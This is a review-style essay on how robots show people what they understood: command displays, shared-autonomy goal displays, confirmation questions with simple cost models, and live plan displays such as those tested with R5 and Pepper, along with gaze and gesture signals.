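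The study is a limited test of whether people catch misunderstandings, because the robot announced every failure. The green bubble also didn't show which command the robot had extracted. In the kitchen, a misheard but valid command would appear in green and might reassure the speaker that the robot had understood.

A later version of the chat window did show the interpretation. In *Improving HRI through Robot Architecture Transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021), 81 people had 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot the names of three areas in a flat by typing commands and leading it around with an avatar. Each green bubble contained the message and the intent the software had assigned to it. Since every participant saw these bubbles, the study can't show what difference they made.

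The study varied whether people saw a live view of how the robot selected its next behaviour, and whether they first built the lesson themselves in a visual programming tool. Seventeen of the 21 people who had only the live view taught the robot all three areas, compared with 13 of the 20 who had neither form of help. The paper reports no statistical test of this difference, and a gap of four people between groups this small could easily be due to chance. The live view didn't improve scores on a quiz about how the robot worked. In the two groups that used the programming tool, 12 of 20 people succeeded, and several ran out of time while still using it.

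Some people mistakenly wrote to the robot as if it were a chatbot that would answer anything, which Hindemith and colleagues attribute to the familiar look of the chat window. In Norman's terms, the window suggested an affordance that the robot didn't have. Others told the robot to follow them and led it to the right place, but never gave the second command, which would have made it learn the area. The bubble showed that the robot had interpreted their first command correctly. Displaying the extracted command can reveal that an instruction was misunderstood, but not that the person has left one out.

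### Correcting a robot while it moves

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) studied people who could correct a robot continuously. The 25 participants steered a robot arm with a game controller, and software helped by estimating which object they wanted and moving the arm towards it. This arrangement, called shared autonomy, suits people who find it hard to control every joint of an arm with a joystick but still want to decide what it does.

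The software blends the person's movement with its own:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the movement the person asks for with the joysticks, u_r is the movement that would take the arm towards the inferred goal, and u is the movement the arm makes. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the software's confidence in the goal.

Suppose someone steers left towards a green cup at 10 centimetres a second, while the software is fairly confident that they want the white cup on the right. If α is 0.6 and the software steers right at the same speed, the arm moves right at 2 centimetres a second (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). The person can feel that something is wrong, but they can't tell whether they are pushing too gently or the software has picked the other cup.

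Belsare and colleagues compared four ways of revealing the inferred goal:

- A tablet showed the scene with a box around the most likely object.
- The tablet showed boxes around all the candidates, with labels and confidence scores, in colours from red to green.
- A voice named the most likely object whenever the estimate changed.
- A voice read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%, for example "I am 60 percent confident you want to grasp the bottle".

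After the arm had picked something up, each version did the same for the places where it might put the object down. Participants also used the assistance with no display, and the joysticks with no assistance. They tried all six versions in random order on two tasks. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom. In the sorting task, they picked three items out of a clutter of six and put them in the right recycling bins.

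Belsare and colleagues used the software's logs to measure how much of the time its inferred goal matched the one the task called for. All four displays improved this match in both tasks compared with assistance alone, and none was reliably better than the others. The inferred goal also changed less often during a trial with any of the displays. The researchers treat these changes as a measure of how much people had to correct the robot. Software that stuck to the wrong object would also score well on this indirect measure, but that can't explain the result here because the match improved too.

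The software that inferred the goal was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from how people steered. Someone who wants the green cup but sees a box around the white one can catch the misunderstanding while the robot is only drifting in the wrong direction, and push more decisively towards the green cup. Once the box moves, they can stop pushing against the robot.

Showing every possible goal did not consistently help people more than showing only the most likely one. The spoken version named only candidates with over 40% of the probability, so it could name at most two. The tablet version showed every candidate but did no better than a single box. To correct the robot, people mainly needed to know which object it was heading for.

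All four displays helped people coordinate with the robot, but once the researchers had corrected for the number of comparisons, only the single box reliably raised trust, and only in the sorting task. Trust there rose from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. When asked at the end to compare visual and spoken feedback, participants said the visual displays had helped them understand the robot's plan better and had made them trust it more.

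They also chose a favourite version after each task.

| Version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joysticks only | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance, no display | 8% | 4% |
| Voice, most likely goal | 12% | 16% |
| Voice, goals with confidence | 0% | 8% |
| Tablet, most likely goal | 24% | 48% |
| Tablet, all goals with confidence | 52% | 16% |

In the tidy shelving task, about half the participants liked seeing all the confidence scores, although the scores didn't measurably help them. In the cluttered sorting task, they preferred the single box. One participant who had enjoyed the numbers during shelving said of sorting, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

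The longer spoken reports were unpopular in both tasks. People can choose when to look at a tablet but not when to hear a spoken report, and the reports piled up when the inferred goal changed quickly. One participant found that they made it impossible to concentrate on the task. But a few people preferred the voice that named only the most likely object, because it let them keep their eyes on the arm.

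These results carry over only partly to social robots. A person steering a robot arm watches it constantly and can correct it with the hand already steering it. Someone who sends a robot to take Anna a cup may turn away and never see the wrong goal on its screen. Showing the goal is most likely to help users of social robots when they stay nearby and the robot accepts corrections on the way.

Marking the object itself with a box, as this design did, may be useful for any robot that handles objects, because a text display gives only a description. A busy speaker could easily confuse "clean cup" and "green cup" on a screen. A box around the white cup would be harder to misread. Belsare and colleagues didn't compare boxes with written labels, so this is a guess. They recruited participants on a university campus, and they list trials with people who have motor impairments as future work.

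### Checking a command before the robot acts

A robot can also show its interpretation before it moves. Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, asked 21 people to use Tabula, a tablet program for giving robots tasks. A user might say "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draw a path to the garage and then to the kitchen. The software fills in that the robot should pick up the groceries in the garage and put them in the kitchen cabinet. The user can then read the list of steps.

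Six participants wanted to redo their program after reading the steps, and one of them said they knew exactly why the result was wrong. Eleven people found the added steps natural or helpful, and 13 felt they had lost some control. Four people said both. One participant pointed out that a robot moving gravel around a yard would probably have no container to put it in. The study had no comparison group without the list of steps and no physical robot, so it shows how people use such a list but not how many errors it helps them catch.

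Few people will read a list of steps every time they want a cup. In conversation, a robot has three simpler options:

- It can repeat the command back and carry on: "I'll take Anna the clean cup."
- It can ask for confirmation and wait: "Shall I take Anna the clean cup?"
- It can ask a clarifying question: "Which cup do you mean?"

A robot can also include the command it inferred in a question about something else, which dialogue researchers call implicit confirmation. In an example from *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*, a travel system repeats the two cities it has recognised when it asks for the departure time, so the caller can check them. The robot in the kitchen could ask, "Where is Anna, so that I can bring her the clean cup?"

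The right option depends on the kind of error. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), a workshop report, distinguishes non-understanding, where the robot has no clear interpretation, from misunderstanding, where it has a wrong one. A robot can ask for clarification when it doesn't understand, but it has no particular reason to ask when it has misunderstood. The kitchen robot sees only one clean cup, so it would never ask "Which cup do you mean?" If it repeated the command or asked for confirmation, the speaker would have a chance to notice the word "clean".

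*Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (Bonial, Marge and colleagues, 2017) describes a change from only acknowledging commands to repeating them back. Participants gave spoken instructions to a robot in another building or room and read its replies in a chat window. Hidden human operators wrote the replies and drove the robot. In the first experiment, the usual reply to a clear instruction was "Executing". In the second, it was something like "I'll move forward three feet." If the instruction was incomplete, the operators replied that the robot didn't know where to stop and that the person could give it a distance or an object.

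The team had the impression that people became less likely to assume something had gone wrong and to change how they gave instructions. The number of completed actions rose from 829 in the first experiment to 1,069 in the second, with ten participants in each. However, the operators also switched from typing to using buttons in the second experiment, which made replies faster, so the increase can't be attributed to the wording. Because a human listened to the commands, there were also few recognition errors that repeating them could expose.

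When a robot repeats a command back, it only helps if people speak up when the command is wrong. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, collected 240 conversations in which they deliberately had a robot make errors. After each turn, people reported whether they had noticed one. They often noticed an error without showing any sign of it to the robot. This suggests that a robot should wait for an answer when an error would matter, because silence after "I'll take Anna the clean cup" is weak evidence that the command is right.

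In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) tested how people feel about waiting for an answer, which has drawbacks of its own. They start from the idea of grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. The speaker says something, and the listener gives some sign of having understood it. People tend to keep their combined effort low, so they confirm only what might be in doubt.

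In the experiment, 32 people worked across a table from Tiago, a robot with a head, an arm and a moving base. The robot asked half of them for confirmation before acting, and acted without asking for the rest. Within each half, it interpreted requests correctly for eight people and made plausible mistakes for the other eight, such as treating "Can you…?" as a question about its abilities. Everyone stocked the shelves of a pretend grocery shop and, while a timer ran, prepared a pretend injection for a critically ill patient.

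Only the correctness of the robot's interpretation reliably affected how well people felt they and the robot understood each other. They reported more effort when the robot made mistakes and when it asked for confirmation. The figures for confirmation may be unreliable, because several effects in the statistical model have the same margin of error, which is implausibly small for a study with 64 effort ratings. This suggests a problem in fitting the model.

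The interviews are more useful. In the grocery task, people whose robot got things right and asked for confirmation found many of its questions unnecessary, and one "just wanted to press a skip button". In the medical task, people welcomed such questions. One participant called the robot careful and said that a hospital needs such precision. Another, whose robot never asked for confirmation and often got things wrong, began checking for themselves. Before requesting 30 grams of powder, they asked the robot whether it knew which box that was.

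The study measured how people felt, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the questions helped them catch. Six participants also said the medical task didn't feel serious, because they knew it was a simulation. Still, the pattern makes sense, since a question takes the same effort in both tasks but prevents a much worse outcome in the medical one.

Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, argue that robots should choose questions that are easy to answer and narrow down the options quickly. A hard question can lead to a wrong or uncertain answer, and then the robot has to ask again. For example, "The green one or the white one?" is easier to answer than "The one 40 centimetres from the sink?", even if both would identify the cup. It also helps if the robot says what went wrong. In an example from *What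 Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), a restaurant robot asks for the size of a party, then explains that it understood "Mirchi" before repeating the question.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

We can illustrate this with rough numbers for the cup example, all of them assumed. Suppose a wrong delivery wastes 60 seconds, including the trip back and Anna's explanation. Asking "Shall I take Anna the clean cup?" and waiting for an answer takes 4 seconds. If the robot has inferred the wrong command, the speaker notices 80% of the time and takes 10 seconds to correct it. The rest of the time, the speaker says "yes" without really listening, and Anna gets the wrong cup.

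Let e be the share of commands that the robot gets wrong, W the cost of a wrong action, q the cost of the question, c the chance that the speaker catches an error and r the cost of correcting it. The average costs per request are:

Acting at once: eW

Asking first: q + e[cr + (1 − c)W]

Asking saves time overall when ec(W − r) is greater than q. With the numbers above, each question takes 4 seconds and saves an average of 0.8 × 50 = 40 seconds when the robot has got the command wrong, so asking saves time overall if the robot gets more than 10% of its commands wrong.

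Repeating the command without waiting for a reply takes less time but catches fewer errors. Suppose that it adds 1 second, because the robot talks as it sets off, and that the speaker objects to only half of the errors. The time lost over 100 requests is then as follows.

| Commands the robot gets wrong | Act at once | Repeat and carry on | Ask and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 seconds | 275 seconds | 500 seconds |
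| 10% | 600 seconds | 450 seconds | 600 seconds |
| 20% | 1,200 seconds | 800 seconds | 800 seconds |

For an everyday cup, then, the robot should usually just say what it is about to do. Waiting for an answer is the better option only if the robot gets more than 20% of commands wrong. If a wrong action wasted ten minutes instead of one, waiting would become the better option once the robot got about 2% of commands wrong. With the walnut cake, the robot would be right to ask at almost any error rate.

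These figures assume the robot asks about every request or none. It could do better by asking only when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it gets 10 commands in 100 wrong and marks 20 of the 100 as doubtful. If those 20 include eight of the errors, asking about them alone cuts the total time from 600 seconds to 360. If the marks are unrelated to the errors, the 20 will include only two, and the total stays at 600 seconds.

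Robots can't always tell when they are likely to be wrong. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a similar choice with six open vision-language models, which take both images and text. After a robot failed at a task, the model could pick a repair or ask a person what caused the failure. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one added 10, and a question carried a penalty of 3. The simulated person gave the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time.

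With these penalties, a model should ask if its own diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for a question were 1 unit, the threshold would be 82%, and if it were 10, the model should never ask. The models asked at about the same rate even when the penalty for a question changed fourfold, and their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Asking was still useful. In the four models with usable data, accuracy after asking was between 70 and 81%, close to the reliability of the person answering. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy and on stated penalties, and ignore the confidence it reports.

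In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) builds a rule of this kind into a gate that decides whether a robot executes an instruction, asks about it or refuses it. The operator sets a penalty for each kind of mistake. In Derner's main example, the penalty is 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the instruction must be either clear or ambiguous, and P is the probability that it is clear, the average penalty is 5(1 − P) for acting and P for asking, so the robot should act only if P is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the instruction must instead be either clear or unsafe, the penalty is 20 for acting on an unsafe instruction and 2 for asking about it, and the threshold rises to about 95%.

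The gate estimates these probabilities by sampling the language model's answer ten times and combining the results with ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included telling the model the penalty for each mistake. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests.

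Simpler scores can be misleading. *PACT* (2026) proposes dividing a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time and never asks scores 0.80. If it asks one question every ten steps and is right 90% of the time, it scores 0.82, but if it asks at every step and is always right, it scores only 0.50. The score rewards asking selectively, which is sensible for cups, but it gives a mistake about a cup the same weight as a mistake about the walnut cake.

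Any of these rules could miss the mistake in the kitchen. Derner tested the gate on written instructions, and "take the clean cup to Anna" is clear and harmless in writing, so the robot would probably act on it unless the speech recogniser flagged low confidence. Repeating the command aloud gives the speaker a chance to object even when the robot detects no uncertainty.

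## Do people understand a robot better when they can see its goals and current task?

Much of what a robot does is not a response to anyone's instructions. It drives to its charging station, backs away from a wall, or stops because a wheel has jammed. Someone who has just walked into the room has no request to compare these actions with, so they may not be able to tell what the robot is trying to do. Displaying the robot's own plan can show them its goal, and displaying its execution state can show how far it has got.

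### The R5 robot and its drives

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, ran an early test of such a display. Their robot, R5, is a small, cheap vehicle on tracks with sensors on a moving head. It roams in search of people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. R5 takes no spoken instructions and only just counts as a social robot, but it flashes coloured lights to get people to move.

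R5's behaviour comes from six drives, which are roughly its goals. The table lists them from the highest priority to the lowest.

| Drive | What triggers it | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Enough time has passed and an obstacle is close | Shuts down for a while to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
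| Detect Human | R5 has travelled some way since it last found a person, something is close ahead, and a sensor picks up heat | Moves and flashes its lights so that a person will move about in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | Infrared sensors at its corners pick up a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns |
| Roam | R5 is not asleep | Drives around, adjusting its speed near obstacles |

Sleep is a special case because its priority starts very low and rises until R5 has slept. R5 sleeps only beside an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it in the middle of the floor.

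R5's planning software can interrupt a behaviour when the situation triggers a more important drive. Suppose R5 is roaming and approaches someone standing beside a bucket. Its sensor picks up the person's heat, so Detect Human takes over and the lights start to flash. If R5 then gets stuck against the bucket, the current in its motors rises and Protect Motors takes over. Someone watching sees a small vehicle flash its lights, stop and signal again, for no obvious reason.

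The planner reported each step over wifi to a program called ABOD3, which drew the plan as a diagram and highlighted each part as R5 carried it out. Nobody explained the diagram to the observers. The researchers hid most of its lower levels, so observers mainly saw the names of the six drives and which were active.

### What observers understood

In the online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with various objects and a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also showed the live plan. The researchers had matched the two groups on background, giving priority to gender and the number of programmers. In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot, usually for at least three minutes. A large monitor in front of the pen showed the plan some of the time and was off at other times.

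Everyone then described in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which group it came from. The researchers left out another question, about why the robot stopped, because it turned out to be ambiguous in the online experiment, so the maximum score was six.

| Measure | Online, no display | Online, display | Museum, no display | Museum, display |
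|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display made descriptions much more accurate in both experiments (p = 0.0065 online and p = 0.0013 in the museum). Each difference is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a diagram that nobody explained. The museum score is harder to read as a proportion because its maximum is unclear. The researchers reworded the question about stopping and say they counted the answers, which would make the maximum eight, but their table still gives six.

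People's own reports of whether they understood the robot did not always match the accuracy of their descriptions. In the online group without the display, two thirds said they understood what the robot was trying to do, yet their descriptions earned less than a third of the available points. The display nearly doubled the accuracy of the descriptions online but hardly changed how many people said they understood, whereas in the museum it raised both.

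Even with the display, many people misunderstood the robot. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an earlier report on the online experiment, quotes several people with science or technology degrees who had seen the plan. One thought R5 might be making a 3D map and was perhaps about to throw something into the bucket. Two others thought its goal involved a picture in the pen. They seem to have inferred a plausible purpose from the objects around the robot, although the display included a drive called Detect Human. Scores also varied more among people who saw the display, which suggests it helped some of them a great deal and others very little. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people who aren't used to such diagrams might do better with another kind of display, such as explanations in ordinary language.

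The names on the display may account for some of the improvement. Someone who had read "Detect Human" could describe the robot's task without having to infer it from the robot's behaviour. This is still useful in a museum or a care home, where people need to know what a robot is for. But participants did not have to predict what R5 would do next. A harder test would be to ask them what happens if the motors jam while the lights are flashing, because they would need to know which drive has priority as well as the drives' names.

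The scoring had a similar weakness, because only one person marked the answers and nobody checked whether someone else would have given the same points. The marker could also have recognised which group an answer came from if it borrowed the names of the drives. In the museum, the researchers assigned people by time of day rather than at random. Those who saw the display were eight years younger on average, and nine of the 27 had a science or technology degree, compared with five of the 28 who did not see it. The online groups were better matched and showed almost the same improvement, so these differences probably don't explain much of the improvement.

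The live view that Hindemith and colleagues tested did not improve quiz scores, perhaps because their participants were busy teaching the robot, whereas R5's observers only had to watch.

### Does seeing the plan make a robot seem less like a person?

Wortham and colleagues had an ethical reason for wanting people to understand R5. In 2010, researchers from robotics, law, the arts and the social sciences met at an event run by two British research councils and drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints the rules, which first appeared online in 2011. The fourth is that designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent."

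The commentary on this rule gives the example of a robot toy whose owner has become attached to it. The manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires and charge the owner for meeting them. The group did not object to robots that seem intelligent, but wanted anyone who owns or uses one to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. They found this rule the hardest of the five to word.

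The principles have no legal force, although a British standard on the ethical design of robots incorporates them. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the organisers gave the group little guidance and did not ask for a document. The academics wanted something to show for their time. Bryson helped to write both the principles and the R5 studies.

The fourth rule doesn't require a live display. Boden and colleagues suggest that robots could carry something like a bar code, or that owners could use a register to look up what a robot does. R5's entry might describe how it searches for people and finds them by their heat, but an onlooker couldn't use the entry to tell whether the robot had stopped to sleep or because of a motor problem.

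Online, 65% of the people who saw R5's plan said the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of those who did not (p = 0.050). The researchers had expected people who saw the plan to be less inclined to describe the robot in human terms. The two groups rated its intelligence almost the same. At the museum, people who saw the plan were also more likely to say the robot was thinking, but the difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

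Wortham and colleagues suggest that the number of steps in the plan surprised people because they assume it is easy to move around a room. The names of the drives may also have contributed, since "Detect Human" and "Protect Motors" sound like intentions. But "yes" may not have been a mistake, because R5 does select among several possible actions according to what it senses, and some people would call that thinking. We can tell whether people knew what the robot was doing from their descriptions of it, but not from their willingness to use the word "thinking".

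The display may also have made the robot more enjoyable to watch. In the museum, 12 of the 27 people who saw the plan said they felt happy and ten said they felt excited. Of the 28 who did not see it, five said they felt happy and five said they felt excited. The difference in overall emotional response was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

R5 looks like a toy tank, and people might respond differently to a robot with a head and arms that displays its plan. In *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots*, Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study with one such robot, Pepper. People interacted with it and rated its intelligence, humanlikeness and agency, roughly its capacity to act for purposes of its own. Preliminary results suggest that people may attribute more agency to Pepper when it shows its goals and behaviour. The pilot is weak evidence against the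 view, generally held by researchers, that transparency makes a robot seem less humanlike, and agency is only one part of seeming human.

What a robot reveals about itself probably matters more than how much it reveals. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged eight to ten interacted with a robot, which told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less, partly because they saw it as less humanlike. R5's display was also accurate, but it showed a list of goals, which can make a robot sound more like an agent. A live plan may therefore be the wrong choice for designers who want to keep people from imagining that a robot has feelings, even if it helps people understand what the robot is doing.

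### When the robot is in another room

People watching R5 could see it move, but someone who sends a robot to another room for a drink can't see whether it is looking for the bottle, has dropped it or is stuck in a doorway. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) tested whether a second robot could keep people informed. Thirty adults asked for water, crisps or fruit, and the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm, went to another area to fetch it.

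Each person tried two versions of the system, and the researchers varied which came first. In one version, Pepper stayed with the person, announced what the other robot was doing and showed its progress on a tablet. In the other version, the person heard nothing about the other robot's progress unless the task ultimately failed.

The software sorted everything the Stretch did into seven execution states: idle, navigating, searching, grasping, failed, recovering and delivering. It changed state only at milestones, such as reaching a destination or completing a grasp, so that people didn't have to follow the constant small adjustments a robot makes as it steers and moves its arm.

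| Measure | No progress reports | Reports from Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fetching time spent attending to the task | 15.8% | 84.6% |
| Time until the system sent the command | 33 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Time spent fetching | 163 seconds | 137 seconds |
| Total time | 196 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Attempts to grasp the object | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Successful deliveries | 87% | 90% |
| Self-rated understanding (1–5) | 3.12 | 4.31 |
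| Self-rated reliability and control (1–5) | 3.36 | 4.18 |

Most people (83%) preferred the version with reports, while 10% preferred the one without. People also found the version with reports more engaging and enjoyable.

The increase in attention is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used video to estimate how much of the time people were turned towards areas relevant to the task. Pepper's spoken reports and the progress shown on its tablet gave people something relevant to look at. Without the reports, people had little to watch because the robot doing the work was out of sight, so someone who got on with something else counted as inattentive.

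Attending to a robot's task also leaves less time for other things. Judging from the averages, people attended to the task for nearly two minutes per errand with the reports and for less than half a minute without them. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a gain in engagement, but it could be a drawback for someone who sent a robot to get a drink so that they could keep reading. People working with a robot on something urgent might welcome the same reports. A better test would be whether people notice problems when they occur and can otherwise do something else.

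The average total time was nine seconds shorter with the reports, but this difference was not reliable (p = 0.27). The reports added 16 seconds at the start because of extra turns in the conversation, while fetching took 25 seconds less. The researchers suggest that the Stretch may have had more trouble grasping objects in the version without reports, for reasons unrelated to the reports. If the objects had been equally easy to grasp, the version with reports might well have been slower. An extra 16 seconds hardly matters for a three-minute errand, but it would matter more if people made many short requests.

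When the Stretch failed at something, Pepper told the person and also asked whether the Stretch should try again. In the other version, the Stretch started its recovery without asking. The people Pepper asked therefore had more control as well as more information, and either could have raised their rating of the system's reliability and their sense of control. A third version could separate these effects by having Pepper say "It couldn't pick up the bottle, so it's trying again" without waiting for an answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the two extremes, and mention reporting only failures as one alternative.

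The rating of understanding has the same limitation as the online R5 viewers' reports that they understood the robot's objective, because nobody had to say what the Stretch was doing at a given moment or why it was taking so long. People who received the reports could probably have answered, since Pepper had just told them, but the size of the improvement is unknown. Ratings of this kind also tend to accompany favourable attitudes. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that people who scored a robot higher on their transparency questionnaire also tended to trust and accept it more. In the Pepper study, understanding and enjoyment rose together, so people may have rated their understanding higher partly because they enjoyed the interaction.

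### When the plan comes from an instruction

R5's programmers gave it its goals, so anyone who could describe its plan correctly also knew what it was supposed to do. This isn't true of a robot that takes instructions. An onlooker could correctly describe the kitchen robot's plan to take Anna the white cup, and get full marks on a test like the one for R5, without knowing that the robot had misheard the speaker.

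*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets users compare their instruction with a robot's plan before the robot moves. The user types a request such as "Clean up the table by putting everything in the box." A language model receives the request, the positions of the objects and a list of actions that a pair of robot arms can perform. It returns a plan made of actions such as picking up a bowl and placing it in the box. The user can open each action to see the smaller movements within it.

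The user can also run the plan in a simulation that includes the physics of the objects. The simulation shows what a written plan may not, such as whether a bowl will land in the box or hit the edge and fall off. If something looks wrong, the user can reword the request, reorder the actions or change an action's details, then run the simulation again.

In the experiment, 35 people used three versions of the system to set a table, prepare a snack or clean up. One version had every feature, another showed only the main actions and did not allow editing, and a third had no visible plan. People felt more in control and found the robot more transparent with the full system than with the version that hid the plan. As in the study with Pepper, the full system gave people more control as well as more information, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the plan. Participants also typed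 their requests, so speech recognition errors could not occur.

The software checks its own plans, but not for misunderstandings. One check makes sure the gripper will be close enough to the object it is meant to grasp, and corrects the position if it isn't. If the robot misheard "green cup" as "clean cup" and planned to pick up the white one, this check would help it do so more reliably. Only the person who asked for the green cup could tell that the plan was wrong.

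For people to catch a misunderstanding, the display has to include the part of the instruction that the robot could have got wrong. The seven states in the study by Zhao and colleagues are the same whichever object the robot is fetching. If the kitchen robot reported only "searching", "grasping" and "delivering", the speaker would hear the same three words whether it was fetching the green cup or the white one. "Searching for the clean cup" takes barely longer to say and gives the speaker a chance to stop the robot while it is still at the counter.

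In the version with reports, people confirmed their request to Pepper before the Stretch set off, which is one reason the Stretch started later. This confirmation could catch a misheard request, whereas the later reports could show that the robot was stuck. The experiment can't separate their effects. Its categories of failure include navigation errors, failed grasps and system crashes, but not fetching the wrong thing.

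If a robot names the object when it asks permission to retry, the question can also serve as an implicit confirmation: "I couldn't pick up the clean cup. Shall I try again?"

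## What can gaze, gesture, movement and lights tell people about what a robot understood?

A robot can also show which of two cups it is about to fetch without naming it, by looking at the cup or reaching for it in a way that rules out the other. People can take in these signals without reading or waiting for a sentence to end, but each signal conveys only part of an instruction. The table shows which part, for a kitchen robot that has heard "take the clean cup to Anna".

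| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Glance | Which cup, or which person | Which word picked out the cup, and what the robot will do with it |
| Nod | That the robot has accepted an instruction | Which instruction |
| Shrug or puzzled face | That the robot has no usable instruction | Whether the hearing, the parsing or the vision failed |
| Reach | Which cup, before the hand gets there | Why that cup, and who will receive it |
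| Visible failed attempt | The action, and roughly what prevents it | Whether anyone asked for it |
| Light | A state, such as listening or stopped | The action, the object and the recipient |

If a robot hears "clean" instead of "green" and glances at the white cup, the speaker can see that it has picked the wrong cup, which is enough to prompt a correction even though the glance can't show what the robot misheard. If the robot had misheard the name "Anna" instead, it would glance at the right cup, which would look reassuring despite the error.

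### Looks, nods and shrugs

Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) tested nonverbal signals on a robot that made real recognition errors. In their study, *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, 21 people taught the names of three coloured buttons to Leonardo, an expressive humanoid that could not speak. The participants pointed at each button and named it, checked that the robot knew the names, and then had it switch all the buttons on.

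Some people met a responsive version of the robot Leonardo. Its eyes followed their pointing hand and their face, and it blinked and shifted its posture. It shrugged with a questioning expression when it could not parse what they said, when they named a button without pointing in a way it could detect, or when they asked for an object it did not know. The other version stared straight ahead until it was about to press or point at a button, and nodded or shook its head only in answer to direct questions.

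The researchers timed 18 of the sessions from video, nine with each version. Sessions with the responsive robot averaged three errors, compared with six for the other robot.

| Errors in the session | Responsive robot | Unresponsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 101 seconds | 175 seconds |
| None or one | 64 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Two to four | 119 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Five or more | 118 seconds | 401 seconds |

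Each of the lower rows is based on only a few people, and the last row compares sessions with at most six errors to sessions with up to 11. Still, the videos show how the time was lost. When the vision system missed a pointing gesture, the responsive robot did not look at the button, so its teacher saw the problem at once. With the other version, people learned that the robot had no name for the button only when they later asked it to do something with that button. They often looked into its eyes for a reaction, although its stare was unrelated to what it had detected.

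People who taught the responsive robot also said they understood it better, though the reported p-values are consistent only with one-tailed tests. They did not rate the interaction as more effective, even though it took much less time. The two versions of the robot differed in gaze, shrugs and general liveliness, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Gaze suited this task because the uncertain part of the instruction was a place. A person points at a button, the robot looks at a button, and the person can see whether the two match. Gaze cannot show in the same way which words the robot recognised. Leonardo's shrug signalled some speech errors, but only when the robot could not parse the sentence or act on it. "Take the clean cup to Anna" is a valid sentence, so a robot built this way would not shrug at it.

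A nod alone would make this worse, because the robot would nod whether it had recognised the right command or the wrong one. If it looked at the white cup and then at Anna before nodding, the speaker could check the object and the recipient, but not whether the robot would bring the cup or wash it.

People also draw conclusions from how a robot moves while it practises. *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers’ perceptions* reports an online experiment in which 167 people imagined they had taught a robot a physical task, then watched it practise. The robot's gaze, arm speed and type of pauses changed how confident and eager to learn it seemed. A teacher might well use these impressions to decide whether to give another lesson. But a robot can pause because its software is slow, or move smoothly while carrying out the wrong command. Its apparent confidence is evidence that it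 understood only if designers tie its speed and pauses to the software's level of certainty.

These signals probably matter most when people have a lot to keep track of. In *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations*, Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016) made a shared task harder by giving people more steps to memorise or by interrupting them. The robot's nonverbal behaviour helped people remember more and finish sooner when the task was hard, but had little influence when it was easy. Similarly, a robot's glance at one of six cups could save a busy cook a mistake, but would add little if there were only one cup on the counter.

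### Reacting at the right moment

While someone is speaking, listeners give small signals, such as a nod or "mm-hm", that linguists call backchannels. In *Discovering SOCIABLE*, Andriella, Huertas-García and colleagues extended the idea to a robot that reacts to what people do with their hands. At a fair in Barcelona, 114 visitors sat opposite a TIAGo robot and tried to spell the name of a Nobel laureate with five lettered tokens chosen from a larger set. An electronic board detected when someone lifted a token.

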